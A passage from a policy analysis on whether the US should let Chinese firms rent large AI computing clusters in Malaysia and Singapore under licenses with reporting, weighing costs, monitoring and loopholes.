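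The table treats all rented computing as visible, which favors the argument for keeping the rental route open. A captive provider in Johor might have told the authorities no more than the owner of a smuggled cluster in China would.

### Renting under license, with reporting

Washington could also let Chinese companies keep renting large clusters if their providers obtained licenses and reported what they were doing. The November rule already provides for licenses, and BIS could reuse conditions it has set for H200 sales to China, which require a list of remote users and limits on who may receive models trained on the chips.

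A licensing system that aimed to keep rentals visible would ask more of providers than most do now. They would have to:

- trace each large customer's owners, and check again when the ownership or the contract changes;
- report the number and type of chips each restricted customer uses, and for how long;
- ask the customer to declare its work, and compare the declaration with power, network and telemetry readings;
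- admit inspectors, and write contracts that allow a quick cutoff if the declaration turns out to be false.

Most of the measurements exist already. Customer relationships would be a harder problem, because many operators have promised confidentiality, and Chinese law may stop some customers from disclosing their owners to an American agency. Bare-metal customers would also have to accept some monitoring that they can't control. Reporting would cost little compared with a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but a marketplace with thousands of small customers might refuse Chinese ones rather than report on them.

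The host government could collect the reports instead of BIS. The analyst Royce Tan has proposed a version of this for Malaysia, with confidential reporting. Singapore may be better placed to try it, since it already wants "trusted access" for its companies. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised its cooperation and said it could shape a standard for trusted AI data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). Chinese tenants might find it easier to report to Singapore than to Washington, though Washington would then have to trust Singapore's checks.

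American cloud companies are another option, since they are under American jurisdiction and exempt from the new license requirement for the region. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* predicts that the exemption will create a two-tier market that favors them over local operators. Licensed Chinese customers would be easier to monitor and cut off if they moved to American providers, but those who avoid American providers for that reason would be unlikely to agree to move.

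Licensing would not catch a covert program directly, because its operators would not apply or would lie in their application, but it could make the program easier to find. If ordinary developers could rent legally by reporting, a large cluster with no license and no clear customer would deserve attention. But a developer could run its experiments on a licensed cluster and its final training run on smuggled chips.

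The system would also leave Chinese companies with much of the computing power that the rule is supposed to take away. BIS could limit this by licensing only moderate clusters. With about 3,700 H100s, a customer could train a model slightly larger than Llama 3 70B in 90 days, but a run like Grok 4's would take more than twelve years. Companies that want to train frontier models would then still have a reason to seek computing power elsewhere.

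Providers and customers have little reason to report unless BIS both grants licenses and promises not to penalize past rentals that an operator discloses. BIS did not grant licenses for Alibaba's and ByteDance's H200s. If it grants few or none by the February deadline, the rule will in effect ban large rentals, and the developers most determined to train large models will have the strongest reason to look for chips elsewhere.
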